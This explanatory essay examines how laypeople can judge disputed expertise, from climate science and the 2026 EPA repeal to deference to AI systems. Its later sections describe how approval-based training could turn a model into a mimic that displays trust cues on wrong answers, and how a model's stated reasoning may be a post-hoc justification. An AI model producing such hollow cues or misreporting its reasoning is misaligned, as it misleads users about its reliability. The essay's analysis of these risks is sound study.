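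At some point the layperson has to trust an institution. Anderson's Wikipedia articles and the consensus studies all rely on journals and academies. Someone who thinks the journals suppress sound dissent can discount all of this evidence, and searching the same sources further won't change their mind. But the five authors' careers count against this suspicion. Curry published 192 peer-reviewed papers, and Christy helped lead a chapter of a UN assessment, which would have been difficult if the field had shut dissenters out completely.

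The evidence strongly favours the mainstream's central claims that people have caused most of the recent warming and that it is already doing harm. The five authors have a stronger case when they argue that economic estimates are uncertain and extreme scenarios are overused, but neither point shows that the danger is small.

### A repeal without the science

When the EPA published its final repeal in February 2026, it did not base the decision on any criticism of the science (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*). It argued instead that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. The repeal is therefore not a sign that government scientists had changed their minds, though a layperson might take it as one.

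In a footnote, EPA (2026) said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report "for any aspect of this final action", partly because of concerns that commenters had raised. In Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*, Dessler said the agency "couldn't defend it in court". That is one possible reason. Another is that the EPA's argument was purely legal and did not need the report. The EPA added that its administrator still had concerns about the science behind the 2009 finding.

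The agency also argued that the vehicle standards were futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only about 0.037°C by 2100. To get this figure, it assumed, for the purposes of the rule, that the climate models were valid. Curry had written that it was difficult to argue that such models were "fit for any policy-relevant purpose".

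States, cities, health organisations and young people have challenged the repeal. On October 5, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues or to put the case on hold. By late November, the Climate Litigation Database's entry *American Public Health Association v. EPA* listed no ruling on whether the repeal was lawful. A win for the EPA on its main argument would show what the Clean Air Act allows, but it would not be evidence about the climate.

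### Telling people about the consensus

Anderson admits that many people do not make the judgments she thinks are easy. In 2010 only 50% of Americans believed that most scientists thought global warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. She partly blames journalists who "balance" mainstream scientists with dissenters. In one analysis she cites, nearly 60% of articles on climate change in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about its existence or causes, compared with 9% of those in New Zealand and Finnish newspapers.

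An obvious remedy is to tell people how many scientists agree. In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read this and also that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read about something else.

The 97% message substantially improved people's estimates of the scientific consensus, by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about climate change changed by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and their support for public action did not clearly increase. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

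The messages worked better on people who leaned to the right or had little trust in climate scientists, which counts against the fear that such messages push these people further from the consensus. These people had also underestimated the consensus more at the start, so they had more to correct. The participants were online volunteers. The researchers measured the effects straight after the message, so the results don't show how long even the small changes in belief last.

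## Can a layperson solve the problem at all?

People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree still have to trust whoever counted the scientists. Levy thinks novices in an ongoing dispute can rarely do much better than trust someone in this way. He accepts that Goldman's cues distinguish reliable experts from unreliable ones, but denies that novices know enough to apply them in the disputes where they most need help.

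### Why sound cues may not help

Levy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Goldman's cues are sound, because reliable experts do tend to have better records, fewer distorting interests and more independent support.
2. When a dispute lasts, both sides can appeal to the cues. Each side has people with doctorates, ready answers to objections and suspicions about the other side's funding.
3. The novice must therefore judge whose cues are genuine.
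4. Judging this reliably takes expertise in the field, or in how different fields relate to each other.
5. Novices have neither, so their own judgments about the cues give them no good reason to prefer one side.

For the second step, Levy argues that if a cue clearly favoured one side, people would usually have used it already and the dispute would be over. The argument therefore applies best to long-running public controversies, and much less to a patient who discovers that one of two surgeons has no licence. But Levy sees limits to what a layperson can judge even in everyday cases. If new brake pads work well, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the car needed them.

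Levy's best example is the requirement that experts who agree should be partly independent. Climate contrarians often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To assess that charge, a novice has to know how much scientists ought to rely on one another, and they ought to do so a great deal. A biologist may reject a hypothesis because it conflicts with the theory of evolution, though she is not an expert on that theory. She ignores whole lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's part of the work. A layperson who thinks good scientists make up their own minds could mistake this reliance for corruption.

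The right amount of reliance also varies between fields. An outsider can learn that neuroscientists should listen to the physicists who improve brain scanners, but only a specialist can tell how much weight the physicists' findings deserve. Citation counts don't help much, since dissenters may get few citations either because their work is poor or because mainstream experts have united against them.

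Levy concludes that people use the cues only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts its professors, and someone who trusts a news channel trusts the experts it invites. Levy thinks the average *New York Times* reader and the average Fox News viewer both respond rationally when they rely on a caption giving an expert's position. If one ends up with worse beliefs, it is because they started with worse sources, and checking the captions more carefully would not help.

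### Novices as trespassers

Linus Pauling trespassed on medicine by relying on his own assessment of evidence in a field he did not know. By definition, only experts can trespass, but Levy argues that a novice who judges whether climatologists depend too much on one another makes the same mistake with fewer qualifications. If we should distrust a physicist's verdict on such a question, we should distrust a novice's at least as much. The novice does less harm, because hardly anyone will adopt an opinion on a novice's authority.

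Levy would put less effort into advising novices and more into improving the environment in which they get information. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller's reputation, governments made rules, and traders formed associations and stock exchanges. He wants similar measures for information, so that reliable news outlets reach more people, charlatans attract less attention than real experts, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims.

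This is sensible, because a shopper can buy safe milk without knowing how to test it. Levy admits that this approach could give governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse. Someone also has to decide which outlets are reliable. Specialists could do it, but in many of these disputes a large part of the public distrusts them.

### What novices can still do

In 2001, Goldman thought that many novices face daunting situations, but that a few verified track records can sometimes help. Levy seems to demand more precision than a novice needs. Suppose each independent opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 4. A novice may not know whether 1,000 mainstream scientists are worth 4 independent opinions or 40. If the novice is confident that the dissenters are worth no more than 3, the evidence still favours the mainstream by at least 4 to 1.

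A contrarian will say that the mainstream counts as only one opinion. The novice then needs a reason to count it as more, such as the agreement of the American, Chinese and Russian academies. The novice must put some trust in reports of that agreement, but both sides of the dispute can accept those reports.

Levy grants in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because the novice can build on what the experts agree about. Suppose two doctors agree that an X-ray shows a shadow and that the shadow is harmless if it was there five years ago, but disagree about whether it was. The patient can't read an X-ray but can find the old one and ask a third doctor whether the shadow is on it, which is a much easier question. But experts don't always disagree about something so easy to isolate, and the lay judges in Carro and colleagues' debates were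 still often wrong after hearing both sides.

In 2020, the philosopher Johnny Brennan was less optimistic than Anderson that laypeople could use her tests well. He thought that people with mistaken opinions need the tests most and are the least likely to use them correctly. He proposed that novices also assess themselves when they assess experts. A novice might ask, for example, whether the same credentials would have seemed impressive if the expert had taken the other side. For many participants in the experiments by Kahan and his colleagues, the answer would have been no.

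Self-monitoring can reveal a double standard but can't supply missing knowledge. Brennan considers William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are changing the climate, a trespasser, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy replies that the problem is even harder than Brennan thinks, because climate science needs physicists. Brennan called his optimism "reserved", and in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective he agreed that two critics, Jamie Watson and Martin Hinton, were right to temper it further.

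### Does the argument prove too much?

If novices cannot judge experts, it is unclear how they can judge the institutions that vouch for experts. Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer accuse Levy of radical scepticism about whether novices can learn anything from experts. In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), Levy calls this a misreading. He thinks novices gain knowledge from experts and can be rational in believing it. He denies only that the cues provide the kind of foundation Goldman wanted.

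This position is consistent. A person with a working thermometer can learn the temperature without being able to show that the thermometer works. But someone with a broken thermometer may trust it just as much, and on Levy's view neither person can do much to find out who is right. He advises people to "trust well", but admits that this advice may not be very useful. Goldman wanted to give people in this situation a way to find out, though Hardwig had doubted that there was one.

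Levy also goes too far if he means that all trust must grow from earlier trust. Galen's onlookers could see whether the fever returned on the day he had predicted, whatever they thought of doctors. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated how a whole community might learn whom to trust from nothing. They used the judgments of 376 Americans on 1,200 general knowledge claims, half of them true, and turned each person into a simulated agent with an urn containing one ticket for every agent. In each round, an agent:

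1. picks a claim at random and draws a ticket to choose an adviser;
2. compares the adviser's probability for the claim with its own, once the simulation reveals the truth;
3. adds a ticket for the adviser if the adviser was closer, and a ticket for itself if not.

The agents started with no opinion about who was any good. In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between agents' accuracy and how often others consulted them rose to about 0.81. When the agents pooled their tickets, the community found its best members faster.

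Douven and Kriegeskorte describe how trust could arise but leave open whether it would be justified. None of their agents tries to deceive the others, and tickets added after lucky early successes stay in the urns. Most importantly, the agents learn the truth after every round. If they didn't, they would have no reason to add a ticket for one adviser rather than another. The model therefore counts against Levy's view in fields with regular, visible outcomes, but not on Nguyen's cognitive islands or in disputes about whose predictions came true.

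### After finding an authority

The philosophers Linda Zagzebski and Arnon Keren hold that if a novice does find someone far more reliable, that authority's opinion should preempt, or replace, the novice's own reasons. On the rival total-evidence view, the novice should add the opinion to those reasons and give it a lot of weight.

The main argument for preemption is that people are less accurate if they defer only some of the time. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a patient about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the doctor will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A patient who always defers will be right 90% of the time, but one who overrules the doctor in a random fifth of their disagreements will be right 84% of the time.

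But the patient's own opinion should still affect how confident they are in the doctor's answer. They should be 93% confident when they agree with the doctor and 86% confident when they disagree. Someone who ignored their own opinion would be 90% confident in both cases. The two views recommend the same answer every time in this example, but the total-evidence view gives better confidence levels. The difference could matter to a patient deciding whether to get a second opinion before a risky operation.

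Preemption also has trouble with authorities who make gross errors. If a trusted doctor prescribes 400 tablets a day, a patient who has set aside all their own reasons has no grounds to object. A defender of preemption can say that this doctor is clearly no authority on the dose, but the patient has to use their own view of the dose to reach that conclusion. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), which assumes a preemptionist account, acknowledges a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something on that authority. It also distinguishes authority from expertise. A fine cardiologist with a poorly founded belief about one drug is still an expert, but not an authority on that drug. Novices who want to defer completely therefore have to find out whether an expert is also an authority on the question at hand.

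### Deferring to an AI system

Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption become stronger with an AI system that is more accurate than any doctor and never gets tired, even though preemption may seem especially attractive then. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already considered everything they know. AI systems can also shape what people see and read, so users may not notice that their sources have become unreliable. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict no longer has reasons for her conclusion.

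The last objection is weaker for language models, which will explain an answer at length, though the explanation may not be how they reached it. Lange proposes that users should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference in four cases:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
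- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since the user defers unless an exception applies. The third exception, when two equally reliable systems disagree, covers the novice–expert problem. Lange tells the user to stop deferring in that case, but the user still needs another way to choose. The fourth exception is the easiest to handle, because the user can give the system the missing information and see whether its answer changes.

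Lange adds that this approach keeps specialists' skills alive and gives them a reason other than ethics to supervise AI. That is a good argument for doctors, but novices have no such skills to lose. Novices may also be bad at weighing evidence against an AI's answer, since doing research did not make Recchia and colleagues' freelancers more accurate on average.

In 2025, Lange thought few AI systems met the requirements for an authority, though some narrow systems for medical imaging came close after rigorous clinical trials.

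### When cues become targets

Levy worries about "sophisticated mimics", people who display the signs of expertise without being reliable. Training an AI model on human approval could produce such a mimic even if nobody intended it. Raters who cannot tell whether an answer is right may reward whatever they associate with right answers, such as a clear structure, a list of sources or an admission of doubt. Training would then make those features more common in all the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

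Suppose that before training, 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones cite sources and mention uncertainty. A novice who initially thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 67% if the answer does both. If training raises the figures to 98% and 95%, the novice should be only 51% confident. The model may have become more accurate overall, but these features now barely help the novice tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

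The argument applies less to cues that a model can display only by being right, such as correct weather forecasts. It applies most to questions whose answers nobody can check, which are also the questions people will most want to ask a superhuman AI.

The best reply is that people can test, copy and question an AI system in ways that no human expert would tolerate. If a doctor is right 90% of the time, you could estimate that accuracy from their last 30 diagnoses only to within about 11 percentage points. A developer can ask an equally accurate model 10,000 questions and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.6 points. The developer can also test how reliable a cue such as confidence is by checking how often the model's confident answers are right, a figure nobody knows for the witnesses at the Read trial.

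Copying also makes it easy to run tests that are hard to run on people, such as the earlier test for sycophancy. A user can ask a chatbot to defend every step of an argument, then start a new conversation and ask it to attack the same steps.

These advantages could make some AI systems easier to assess than any human expert. But copies of a model share the same mistakes, so its answers can be consistent and wrong. If developers train on the results of a test, the test becomes another target, so they need to keep some questions out of training. Most users will also rely on other people to run the large tests, so their trust in the model will depend on their trust in the testers, as Levy would expect.

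### Could a novice check a trustworthy AI?

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose three requirements for AI systems that gather and produce knowledge without constant supervision. The researchers work at Google, which sells such systems, but the requirements are demanding.

Demonstrable competence means that a system passes agreed thresholds in each field, including expert-supervised tests, before it is widely used. It should be able to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also keep up with events, for example by updating what it says about the Church's views when it learns that there is a new pope.

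Falsifiability means that a system states its conclusions in a form that people could prove wrong. On request, it should show which evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make its conclusion false.

Virtuous conduct in an AI system includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its beliefs when the evidence changes. The philosopher Mattias Skipper recommends a similar test for people. According to a summary of it in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, people worth trusting admit what they don't know. But developers may have trained an AI system to make such admissions because raters like them.

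A novice could check parts of each requirement:

| Requirement | What a novice could check | What a novice would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Whether someone independent has published test results for this kind of question | Whether the questions and the marking were any good |
| Falsifiability | Whether the answer names an observable event that would refute it, and whether that event happens | Whether the stated reasoning really produced the answer |
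| Virtuous conduct | Whether the system admits ignorance about a book the novice has invented | Whether it is equally honest when nobody can check |

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. The reasoning a model writes out may be a justification it produced after reaching its answer. Methods for examining a model's internal workings might one day reveal the real process, but they may not scale to the largest models. Explanations can also backfire. Users may ignore a complicated explanation, or trust the system more merely because it gave one.

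The proposal is weakest for superhuman AI. If AI systems come to know more than people in important fields, Marchal and colleagues would judge the systems' reasoning by its plausibility, testability and internal consistency rather than judge the accuracy of their answers. Testability would help wherever someone can carry out the test. But a wrong answer can be plausible and consistent, and a model trained on human approval has been rewarded many times for plausible answers.

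Marchal and colleagues, like Levy, would change the surroundings. They suggest digital signatures that identify which AI agent produced a claim, protected collections of knowledge that people have checked, and standard records of how agents reached their conclusions. They admit that a signature doesn't show whether the source is trustworthy. When two trustworthy agents disagree, a third could examine both records and decide between them. The novice would then have to decide whether to believe the third agent, as jurors must when a judge appoints another expert.
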